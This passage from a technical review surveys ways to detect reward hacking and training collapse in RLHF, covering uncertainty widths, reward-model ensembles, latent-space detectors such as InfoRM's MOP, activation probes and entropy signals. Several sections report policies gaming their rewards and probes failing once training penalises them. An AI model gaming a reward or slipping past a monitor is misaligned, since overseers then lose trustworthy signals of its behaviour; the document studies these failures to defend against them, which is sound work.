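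Suppose the reward is a sum of contributions $c_i$, one from each feature in the last layer, and dropout removes each feature with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to compensate. With many masks, the spread approaches $\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2}$. With $p = 0.1$, a score of 3 made up of nine equal contributions has a spread of 0.33, while a score of 3 from a single feature has a spread of 1.0. The spread is therefore larger when the same score depends on very few features, as it might when a policy exploits one superficial trait. It does not directly measure how much training data resembled the answer.

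### The last-layer confidence width

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single, already trained reward model. Such a model turns each prompt and answer into a list of $d$ numbers, the embedding $e(x,y)$, and multiplies it by the final-layer weights $\phi$ to get the reward. The first step is to summarise all the embeddings from the preference data in one matrix:

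$$M_D = \lambda I + \sum_{i}\;\sum_{y \in \{y_w^i,\, y_l^i\}} e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^\top$$

The small term $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible. The uncertainty of a new answer is then

$$u_{\mathrm{CI}}(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1}\, e(x,y)}$$

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the training data cover the first well and the second poorly, so that $M_D$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. An answer with embedding $(1,0)$ has a width of $0.1b$, and one with embedding $(0,1)$ has a width of $0.5b$. The second answer's reward is five times as uncertain because the training data contained little like it.

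Engineers can invert $M_D$ once, before policy training begins. Each answer then requires about $d^2$ multiplications, or 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, which is negligible compared with running the reward model.

The formula comes from a theorem that, with high probability, the true reward differs from the predicted reward by at most $u_{\mathrm{CI}}$ plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. In practice, Zhang and colleagues tune $b$ by trial and error, so a rise in $u_{\mathrm{CI}}$ is informative, but its absolute size is not a calibrated error bar.

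The width also does not reflect anything the embedding leaves out. Wang and colleagues describe how a reward model gives many different behaviours the same score. If the embedding is the same with and without the hot-water warning, neither the reward nor the width changes when the policy stops including the warning.

Another weakness of $M_D$ is that it counts an embedding as well covered even if no comparison tested it. If every answer in the preference data used headings, the comparisons couldn't show whether headings are good, yet the width for headings would be small. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* has almost the same formula but builds its matrix from the differences between preferred and rejected embeddings, so a feature common to all the training answers cancels out and remains uncertain.

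### What AdvPO's experiment says about timing

Zhang and colleagues tested the width as a measure of uncertainty in a setup like Gao's, with a gold model of 13 billion parameters and a proxy and policy of 7 billion each. The gold model was based on LLaMA-13B for summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and on Vicuna-13B, a chat version of LLaMA, for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. It labelled the response pairs used to train the proxy, and the researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, to provoke severe overoptimisation. Every 10 steps they saved samples and compared the uncertainty with the gap between proxy and gold reward.

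On both datasets, the width generally rose as the gap between the two rewards grew. On TL;DR, the uncertainty of an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, similar in total size to the single 7-billion-parameter model, did not rise steadily with the gap. It still did not after two more models were added.

The TL;DR run is more informative about timing. The uncertainty width stayed flat between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. It rose when they diverged, so it gave no early warning of the gap. It could still rise before gold reward falls, because gold reward has to level off first, and the gap opens then as the proxy keeps climbing. Zhang and colleagues set no alarm threshold and don't date the rise in width or the fall in gold reward, so their experiment doesn't give a lead time.

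They also tried a Gaussian process, which judges an answer by its similarity to a stored sample of 2,000 training answers. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose considerably between steps 100 and 500. The researchers count this against the method because the proxy was still accurate then. But a useful warning signal would also rise before anything went wrong. The same rise could appear if uncertainty increased in every run, healthy or not. Distinguishing between these explanations would require several healthy runs for comparison.

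The width and the reward gap both tend to grow over a run, so the reported correlation between them is weaker evidence than it seems. But this shared trend can't fully explain the correlation, because the small ensemble went through the same training and its uncertainty didn't track the gap on TL;DR.

Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO) puts the width to use during training:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \min_{\|\phi - \hat\phi\|_{M_D} \le b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

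Here $\hat\phi$ is the learned final layer and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an acceptable reference answer to the same prompt. The inner minimum selects, from the final layers consistent with the preference data, the one that scores the policy's answers lowest relative to the reference answers. The policy is then trained to score well even under that layer. Because the same final layer must apply to all answers, the method is less pessimistic than subtracting a separate penalty from each answer's reward.

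In a second experiment, with reward models trained on human preferences, GPT-4 and human annotators preferred AdvPO's summaries in 75% of comparisons with PPO and PPO's in 18%. Against a version of PPO that, like AdvPO, used the reference answers, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%. Much of its advantage over plain PPO therefore came from those answers. On the dialogues, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20% against plain PPO.

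In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues used something close to a stopping rule. For AdvPO, they chose a checkpoint with a high validation reward and no continuous rise in uncertainty, but for PPO they considered only validation reward. They did not test the rule on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it. The width stayed stable under AdvPO and rose under PPO. A stable width is less reassuring when training itself pushes the width down, because the policy may have found errors that the width doesn't reflect.

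### Newer tests of uncertainty and calibration

*RewardUQ* compared an ensemble of small output networks, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. No method was best in every setting, but the Bayesian head ranked first in most, which is encouraging for last-layer methods in general. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned for reward modelling. All these tests used fixed preference data, and none ran inside a reinforcement learning loop.

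*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured calibration on a policy that was changing. A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it calls correct with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The researchers computed it on 25,600 answers that a small Qwen3 policy wrote during each training run. Their judge had an error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between their judge's reward and the truth stayed flat, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

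Calibration can thus last through at least a short period of policy drift. But these tasks had known correct answers, unlike most RLHF prompts. Reward hacking also never occurred, so we can't tell from these runs whether calibration would have worsened before quality fell.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measured ensemble disagreement in runs where they report reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then optimised each version against three smaller reward models while checking its accuracy on school mathematics problems. From the lowest $\beta$ to the highest, mean disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, and their measure of cumulative hacking damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146.

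The ordering fits the idea that disagreement accompanies hacking, but three values would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The paper describes the correlation between disagreement and the reward gap over time only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". It also defines the gap as proxy minus true reward, then interprets a mostly negative gap as a sign that the proxy overestimates quality, when a negative gap means the proxy underestimates it. The study adds little to the case for uncertainty as an early warning.

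### When the reward models share an error

Coste and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation. Hahami and colleagues report that Coste's team replaced the single reward with the ensemble's mean, its lowest score, or its mean minus a multiple of its variance, and found that the last two, more cautious rules reduced reward hacking. In the wine-stain example, all three rules fail because they score the bad answer, on which the models agree, above the disputed one. The disputed answer's scores (3.0, 1.4, 2.5) give a mean of 2.3, a minimum of 1.4, and 1.63 for the mean minus the variance, using a multiple of 1. The bad answer's scores (2.9, 3.0, 3.1) give 3.0, 2.9 and 2.99.

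*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) tested real ensembles and found some failures that no member detected. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training than when the differences came only from that training.

Afrin and Shihab put the limit in mathematical form. Let each of $J$ evaluators score an answer as its true quality plus a shared error $c$ plus an individual error $u_j$, all independent of one another. Then

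$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared error inflates the mean reward but is absent from the disagreement. No cleverer statistic can recover it from the scores alone. An answer worth 3 that every model scores at 3 produces the same numbers as an answer worth 1 that every model overrates by 2 points. Only outside evidence about quality, such as human ratings, can tell them apart.

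The correlation $\rho$ between the errors determines how much an ensemble gains from extra members. With equal error variances, $J$ evaluators are equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true equivalents may be higher, because the tests measured errors against another learned model, and that model's mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. The tests also used best-of-n sampling, not PPO.

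Averaging evaluators from different model families doesn't prevent reward hacking either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the average verdict kept rising. The policy served as the Qwen evaluator, so the panel wasn't fully independent of it. The four verdicts may still have drifted apart as accuracy fell, even though their average rose.

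### Divergence between separately trained reward models

A team can also keep one reward model out of training and use it only as a monitor. The policy trains on model A, while model B, trained separately, scores the same answers without influencing the updates. To make the scores comparable, the team first measures each model's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ on a fixed set of ordinary answers. It then logs the standardised difference at each step $t$:

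$$G_t = \frac{\bar r_A(t) - \mu_A}{\tau_A} - \frac{\bar r_B(t) - \mu_B}{\tau_B}$$

If A's average has risen by 1.9 standard deviations and B's by 0.4, $G_t$ is 1.5. The policy never trains on B, so it has no direct incentive to exploit B's individual mistakes. Unlike the spread of an ensemble, $G_t$ can be positive or negative, and a positive value is worrying because it means A's average has risen more than B's.

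Real improvement cancels out of $G_t$ if the two models respond to it equally, which is an advantage over KL divergence. Shared errors also cancel out, so B needs to differ from A as much as possible. Eisenstein's result suggests that a model built on a different pretrained base should be a better monitor than a copy of A with a new random seed. Using different preference data should also help.

B must also measure quality well. If it is less sensitive to quality than A, its score will rise more slowly even in a healthy run, and $G_t$ will raise a false alarm. A suitable model may be hard to find for open-ended text. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out evaluators from different families and found that the evaluators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. With such a pair, $G_t$ would be hard to interpret from the first step. A team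 can check for this before training by comparing how the two models rank a few hundred answers from the starting policy, and by having people rate some of the answers on which the models differ most.

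## Do the models' internal representations reveal reward hacking sooner?

Detectors that use a model's internal, or latent, representations haven't been shown to give early warning of reward hacking. The best-documented ones do separate hacked answers from ordinary ones, but their readings rise at about the time the hacked answers appear, and the published tests don't measure whether that happens before quality falls. Latent representations are lists of numbers a model computes while producing its output. A reward model computes its score from one such list, called an embedding, and the policy computes similar lists as it writes. Reward hacking may be visible in these numbers even when the scores look normal, because two very different answers can get the same score. Ensembles and held-out reward models compare only the final scores.

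### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model can use anything in the text that helps it predict the labellers' choices, including length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, restrict what it can use. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short latent vector $s$, and a small network $g$ computes the reward from $s$ alone. The aim is to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta_{\mathrm{IB}}\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

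where $X$ is the text, $S$ the latent vector, $Y$ the human ranking, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours a vector that predicts the ranking. The second penalises whatever else the vector retains about the text. Computing these terms exactly is impractical for long texts, so InfoRM minimises a loss derived from a bound:

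$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoRM}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \beta_{\mathrm{IB}} \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big]\Big]$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The model gives each coordinate of $s$ a mean and a spread instead of a fixed value, and the second part penalises any difference between the resulting distribution and a standard Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, which is the same for every answer. The constant $\beta_{\mathrm{IB}}$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the policy's KL penalty.

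A coordinate that ignores the answer has mean 0 and spread 1 and adds nothing to the loss. A coordinate with mean 2 and spread 0.5 has a KL of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss when $\beta_{\mathrm{IB}}$ is 0.1. Training keeps such a coordinate only if it improves the preference predictions enough to offset that increase.

In Miao and colleagues' simulated runs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score fell late in training against an ordinary reward model but kept rising against InfoRM. The compression did little harm to accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, reports that with Llama2-7B the two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate on test pairs like their training data. On RewardBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar pairs, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the ordinary model 64.9%.

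Compression may also cause a monitor to miss some failures. InfoRM is trained to leave out whatever doesn't help predict the labellers' choices, and a detector built on its latent vector can't react to anything the vector leaves out. The last-layer confidence width has the same limitation.

### The Cluster Separation Index

Miao and colleagues noticed in 2024 that hacked answers lay far from the reference model's answers in InfoRM's latent space. The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this distance. An algorithm called DBSCAN groups the current policy's answers into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$, and the index adds up the distance from each cluster's centre $c_i$ to the nearest reference answer, weighted by the number of answers in the cluster:

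$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i| \cdot \min_{s \in S_{\mathrm{ref}}} \lVert c_i - s \rVert$$

If 1,000 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 200. If 50 of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 590, although 95% of the answers haven't changed. The index has no natural scale, since it doubles when the number of answers doubles. A team can compare checkpoints only if it uses the same number of answers for each, and it has to learn from experience what counts as a high value.

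In a run on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues call this timely detection because outliers appeared in the latent space at the same time. But the index measures outliers, so the match shows only that it works as intended and doesn't establish that it warns of a fall in quality. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring "exhibits some latency" and requires running the models on test data.

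### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

The 2025 paper introduces another detector, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which has a built-in baseline. InfoRM first computes latent vectors for many of the reference model's answers, and their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ describe what is normal. For each answer from the current policy, the detector then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

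$$d^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

A deviation increases this distance most in directions where normal answers vary little. Suppose the latent vector has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.25. An answer 2 units from the mean has $d^2 = 1$ if it deviates along the first coordinate and $d^2 = 16$ if it deviates along the second.

If the reference answers follow a Gaussian distribution in $k$ dimensions, their $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that a normal answer lies at least as far out:

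$$p = 1 - F_{\chi^2_k}(d^2) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,p_i < 0.01\,]$$

Here $F_{\chi^2_k}$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise. In the two-dimensional example, the p-values are 0.61 and 0.0003, so only the second answer counts as an outlier. When nothing has changed, about 10 answers in 1,000 have p-values below 0.01 by chance, and rarely more than 17. If 180 do, MOP is 18%, against a baseline of 1%.

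The 1% baseline depends on the Gaussian assumption. Miao and colleagues bring the data closer to a Gaussian by discarding reference answers far from the centre. They also apply a mapping that preserves local structure before they compute distances. Discarding the extremes shrinks $\Sigma$, which makes ordinary answers look more unusual than they are.

Estimating $\Sigma$ from too few reference answers can raise the baseline much further. For perfectly Gaussian 128-dimensional vectors, one of the sizes Miao and colleagues used, the cut-off is a $d^2$ of about 168. If $\Sigma$ comes from only 1,000 answers, estimation error alone puts about 14% of new answers from the reference model above that cut-off. With 10,000 answers, the share is about 1.4%. The mapping may reduce this error by reducing the number of dimensions. A simple safeguard is to run the whole procedure on a fresh batch of the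 reference model's answers and use the share flagged as the baseline.

### Four models and fifteen datasets

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts from 15 datasets. In all 60 combinations of model and dataset, hacked answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. This shows that the pattern holds across many kinds of prompt, but it is less evidence than 60 separate training runs would give, because reinforcement learning used prompts from only two of the datasets. The researchers used the other 13 only to test the resulting policies.

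Both the distance measure and the reward model matter. In a test on Llama2-7B, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily when the researchers used plain Euclidean distance from the reference answers. This weakens the case for the earlier index, which also uses Euclidean distance, though to the nearest reference answer. In the latent space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A team that wants to use MOP therefore has to train an InfoRM model, but it can still use a different reward model for the policy. The clearest results come from runs that used a different reward model, because the policy had no direct incentive to stay close to the reference answers in InfoRM's latent space.

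GPT-4 labelled which answers were hacked, following instructions that named three faults: severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. These faults are easy to see, and a detector that finds them may still miss a fluent answer with a wrong fact or a missing warning. GPT-4 also supplied the win rates used to measure quality, so anything it tends to overlook affects both the labels and the win rates. The researchers say the labels agree closely with human evaluation, citing their own earlier work.

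MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with an ordinary reward model. These policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, fell later in training. Miao and colleagues plot the two curves separately and don't report a lead time.

There is still a statistical reason to expect MOP to warn earlier than a win rate. Suppose 5% of answers have become hacked and now lose every comparison with a fixed rival, where before they won half. The overall win rate falls from 50% to 47.5%, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons for a drop of that size to exceed two standard errors. If MOP flags all the hacked answers, the number flagged in 1,000 rises from about 10 to about 60, far more than chance would explain. The hacking and the damage begin together in this example, but the outlier count reveals them sooner. This advantage depends on the hacked answers being outliers.

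### Stopping a run, or penalising the distance

Both versions of the work propose early stopping. In the 2025 test, Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. The resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained to the end or one trained with a KL penalty. They don't state the MOP level that ended the run, so readers can't check whether they chose it beforehand. They also don't compare MOP with a simpler rule, such as stopping every run at the same step.

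The detector, MOP, rose sharply late in training when $\beta_{\mathrm{IB}}$ was below 0.1, but not when it was 0.1 or higher. The GPT-4 win rates were also best at 0.1. MOP can therefore help a team choose between runs with different settings, but these results don't show how early it would warn of reward hacking within a single run.

Miao and colleagues also put the distance into the training objective, a method they call information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL):

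$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \gamma\sqrt{d^2(x,y)}\,\big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and 0.1 worked best. A KL penalty acts on the probability of every token, whereas IBL lets the wording vary as long as the latent vector stays near normal. On Llama3-8B and Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, winning 25.1% of comparisons and losing 27.3%. With IBL added, InfoRM won 42.1% and lost 18.8%.

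IBL is closely related to the last-layer confidence width that AdvPO uses. Training against the worst plausible reward model leads to a penalty of almost the same form as IBL if the reward is linear in the latent vector, the preference answers resemble the reference model's, and the vectors average zero. Miao and colleagues add the centring on $\mu$ afterwards. The result is a reason to expect the method to work, but it also suggests that MOP and reward-model uncertainty measure much the same thing, which is how unusual an answer is compared with earlier data. A team that logs both should therefore not count them as two independent warnings.

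### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by Miao and several of the same colleagues, looks inside the policy instead of the reward model. A language model passes its internal state through a stack of layers before choosing a token. The paper defines the energy of a state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss is the energy that enters the final layer minus the energy that leaves it:

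$$\Delta E = \lVert h_{\mathrm{in}} \rVert_1 - \lVert h_{\mathrm{out}} \rVert_1$$

If the absolute values of the entries sum to 900 for $h_{\mathrm{in}}$ and 700 for $h_{\mathrm{out}}$, the energy loss is 200. The paper reports that energy loss increases gradually during reinforcement learning, and that an excessive increase accompanies reward hacking.

The proposed explanation is that the policy starts to ignore the prompt. For example, it may learn that praise followed by eight headings scores well for almost any question, and then answer every question that way. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a larger energy loss lowers an upper bound on how much the answer depends on the prompt. This doesn't prove that the dependence itself falls, since it may have been well below the bound all along.

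Adding a penalty on the increase in energy loss to PPO reduced reward hacking and improved the answers across several models and tasks. This supports a connection between the increase and reward hacking, but it doesn't establish how many steps pass between the increase and a fall in quality. Energy loss also increases gradually in ordinary training, so an alarm would have to separate an excessive increase from a normal one.

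### Detectors trained on activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a property from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Training a probe to detect reward hacking usually requires labelled examples of hacked and honest answers.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) look for signs of reward hacking in a model's activations while it is still writing. They first train a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then use linear classifiers on these features to estimate, token by token, how strongly the model is hacking its reward. They test this on several families of models that fine-tuning had already made prone to hacking.

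Such a monitor can flag an answer before it is complete, which would let a deployed system stop generating it. To get early warning of a failing training run, however, a team would have to average the monitor's estimates at each checkpoint and test whether the average rises before an external quality metric falls.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) take a less targeted approach in *Towards Effective Theory of LLMs*. Their framework, Representational Effective Theory, learns a coarse description of a model's computation from sequences of its hidden states. The description consists of "macrostates", and because training is self-supervised, learning them does not require labelled hacks. They report that macrostates support early prediction of behaviours such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. "Early" here seems to mean early within a single answer, as with token-level probes. A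 team could also build a macrostate monitor from an early checkpoint and keep it unchanged while training continues. If sycophantic states then became more common across checkpoints, the monitor would provide a signal during training, but the team would still have to measure its lead time.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) proposes a learned precursor to reward hacking that develops before the hacking becomes visible. The precursor would be a valuable early warning if it were rare in runs that never hack. If it also develops in healthy runs, it indicates a risk, but a team can't use it to decide when to stop.

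Labelled hacks are scarce at the start of a run. Adversarial reward auditing creates them by training one policy to search for answers that the reward model scores too highly, while an auditor network learns to recognise those answers from latent representations. The auditor can then check the main run from its first step. This could catch a known hack while it is still rare, before it affects average quality, but the auditor may miss hacks that the search never found. Detecting individual hacked answers also doesn't by itself show that the auditor gives warning before quality falls.

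### Whether an old detector still works

Training changes the policy's activations, so a probe built at the start may stop working later. But *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that the directions in activation space representing three concepts barely changed. It extracted them separately from a model before reinforcement learning, after ordinary training, and after training in which the model could hack its coding tests. The later directions all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Typical values along a direction can shift even if the direction stays the same, so the alarm threshold may still need adjusting.

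A probe can become less reliable when training penalises the policy for triggering it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run in which such a penalty completely suppressed hacking. At first the probe still raised alarms, all of them false, but by step 400 it had almost stopped. When the researchers tested it on known hacks from other runs, it caught only 48%, compared with 89% before training. The policy's activations had drifted until the probe could no longer recognise many hacks, even though the policy hadn't hacked. This was a single run, but it shows that an alarm rate near zero can mean the detector is failing.

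*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found a partial remedy. Its policies were trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, and could peek instead of solving it honestly. Penalties based on a probe suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96% to 98%. The original probe became less reliable in some of these runs. Training a new probe at each checkpoint restored the score to between 0.97 and 0.98 every time, so the information was still in the activations. Retraining requires labelled examples that are never used to train the policy.

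The puzzle and coding experiments use answers that a program can check, and the accuracy of probes for subtler faults in open-ended chat may change differently over training. Optimising against the detector is a risk in RLHF too. IBL penalises the policy for moving away from normal in InfoRM's latent space, so a low MOP is partly a direct result of the penalty. Miao and colleagues report low MOP values under IBL as confirmation that it works. The GPT-4 win rates are better evidence, because the penalty doesn't act on them directly.

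One way to prevent drift in the activations is to run the policy's answers through a frozen copy of the base model and apply the probe to that copy's activations. Training can then change the probe's inputs only by changing the text. On Countdown, this method matched the strongest alternative, and on a chess task it gave the highest rate of honest solutions. The policy can still learn to write hacks that the frozen model doesn't recognise.

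### Access and computation

The detectors differ in whether they need the policy's internal states or only its answers.

| Detector | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| CSI and MOP | The policy's answers, and preference data to train InfoRM | Scoring each answer with InfoRM, unless it already supplies the reward, plus clustering or a distance calculation |
| Energy loss | The policy's states before and after its final layer | Two sums per token |
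| Probe on the policy | The policy's activations and labelled hacks | A small classifier per token or answer, plus training a sparse autoencoder if the method uses one |
| Probe on a frozen model | The policy's answers, the frozen model's activations and labelled hacks | Running the frozen model on each answer |
| Adversarial auditor | Latent representations and a reward model to attack | Training a second policy and the auditor |

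In a PPO run, most of the compute for monitoring goes to the extra scoring. Monitoring a standard DPO run would also require sampling answers at each checkpoint.

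## Which signals come before training collapse?

Training collapse is a breakdown of the optimisation itself, so its first signs may appear in metrics that the training software already computes. Of these, the training-inference mismatch has the strongest evidence of changing first, although that evidence comes mainly from one kind of model trained with verifiable rewards. Low token entropy early in a run can indicate that the policy will learn badly. Gradient size and the share of clipped tokens tend to jump when the collapse is already under way.

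A policy can collapse because its answers lose variety, because the reward stops producing a gradient, or because numerical errors build up.

| Route | First change | What follows | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of diversity | The policy puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations | Answers to the same prompt become near copies, and better alternatives stop appearing | Repetitive templates, fewer problems solved |
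| Loss of gradient | All answers in a group get the same reward | Every advantage is zero, so updates no longer follow the reward | Reward goes flat and learning stops |
| Numerical instability | The generating and training software disagree more about token probabilities | Updates give some tokens the wrong weight, which widens the disagreement | Garbled text, exploding gradients, falling reward |

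The routes can overlap. Near copies usually get the same reward, so a loss of diversity often leads to a loss of gradient.

### Token entropy

At each position $t$ in an answer, the policy gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability. The entropy of that distribution is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Token entropy is the average of $H_t$ over all positions in a batch. Four equally likely tokens give 1.39 nats. One token at 99% and another at 1% give 0.06 nats, and at that level repeated samples will nearly always continue the same way.

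Verma expects the signals on his dashboard to change 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks, and he considers entropy the most predictive. He treats a steady fall from about 0.4 nats towards 0.05 as a sign that collapse is coming. Successful learning also lowers entropy, so the fall alone justifies reading some samples but not stopping the run.

### When every answer gets the same reward

GRPO can learn from a prompt only if the answers to it score differently. If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, each score equals the group's average, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

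Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often this happens when a check marks each answer 0 or 1. If $g$ answers succeed independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{identical rewards}) = (1-p)^g + p^g \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{variance within the group}] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $g = 8$, about 85% of groups give no gradient ($0.98^8 + 0.02^8 \approx 0.85$). The expected variance is $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 7/8 \approx 0.017$, compared with 0.219 when the policy succeeds half the time.

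The remaining 15% of groups still give a strong signal, so learning continues, but from very few prompts. If one answer in eight succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. Larger groups help only slowly. Doubling the group size roughly halves the value of $p$ below which most groups have identical rewards, from 0.083 with 8 answers per prompt to 0.042 with 16 and 0.021 with 32.

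These formulas need the success rate of each prompt, and an average over prompts can be misleading. Suppose the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 0.5, for which the formula predicts that under 1% of groups have identical rewards, but all of them do. It is safer to log the share of groups with identical rewards directly, or the standard deviation of rewards within groups, which Verma recommends watching regardless of the mean reward. The mean still helps in interpreting an alarm, because a policy that has mastered its training problems, with a success rate of 0.98, also produces identical rewards in 85% of groups.

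*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which the gradient nearly vanished. The run used GRPO to train a policy with 30 billion parameters on groups of four answers, with rewards based on rubrics instead of a single known answer. At step 20, one very large update pushed the policy far from the reference model. From step 21 to step 70, the four answers in each group were nearly identical, the policy loss was exactly zero, and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. Over the same steps, the KL penalty kept pulling the policy back toward the reference model, and the KL term shrank from 0.74 to 0.055, which could have looked like a recovery to an engineer who watched only KL.

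Entropy in this run had dropped to 0.69 at step 4, well before the large update. But it had gone at least that low in three earlier training stages that kept their gradients, so an alarm set at 0.69 would have gone off in those too. The study's preferred early warning is a different measure, called polarisation.

### Too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

A policy can also lose its variety before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, on 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt, no KL penalty and a reward for passing all unit tests. They repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds.

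Aphale and Liu measured pass@1 and pass@10 on 40 held-out problems, every 50 steps during reinforcement learning. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer passes the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
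| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

In this experiment, the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning did worst after it, yet teams often start from the checkpoint that scores highest on this measure.

With one seed, the policy fine-tuned for 5.8 epochs fell from a pass@1 of 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200, and its pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176. At a success rate of 0.020, the formula above gives 85% identical groups, which would explain why the policy stopped learning. However, Aphale and Liu calculated that share from the evaluation problems and did not count identical groups in training. The policy also partly recovered, reaching a pass@10 of 0.331 by step 400.

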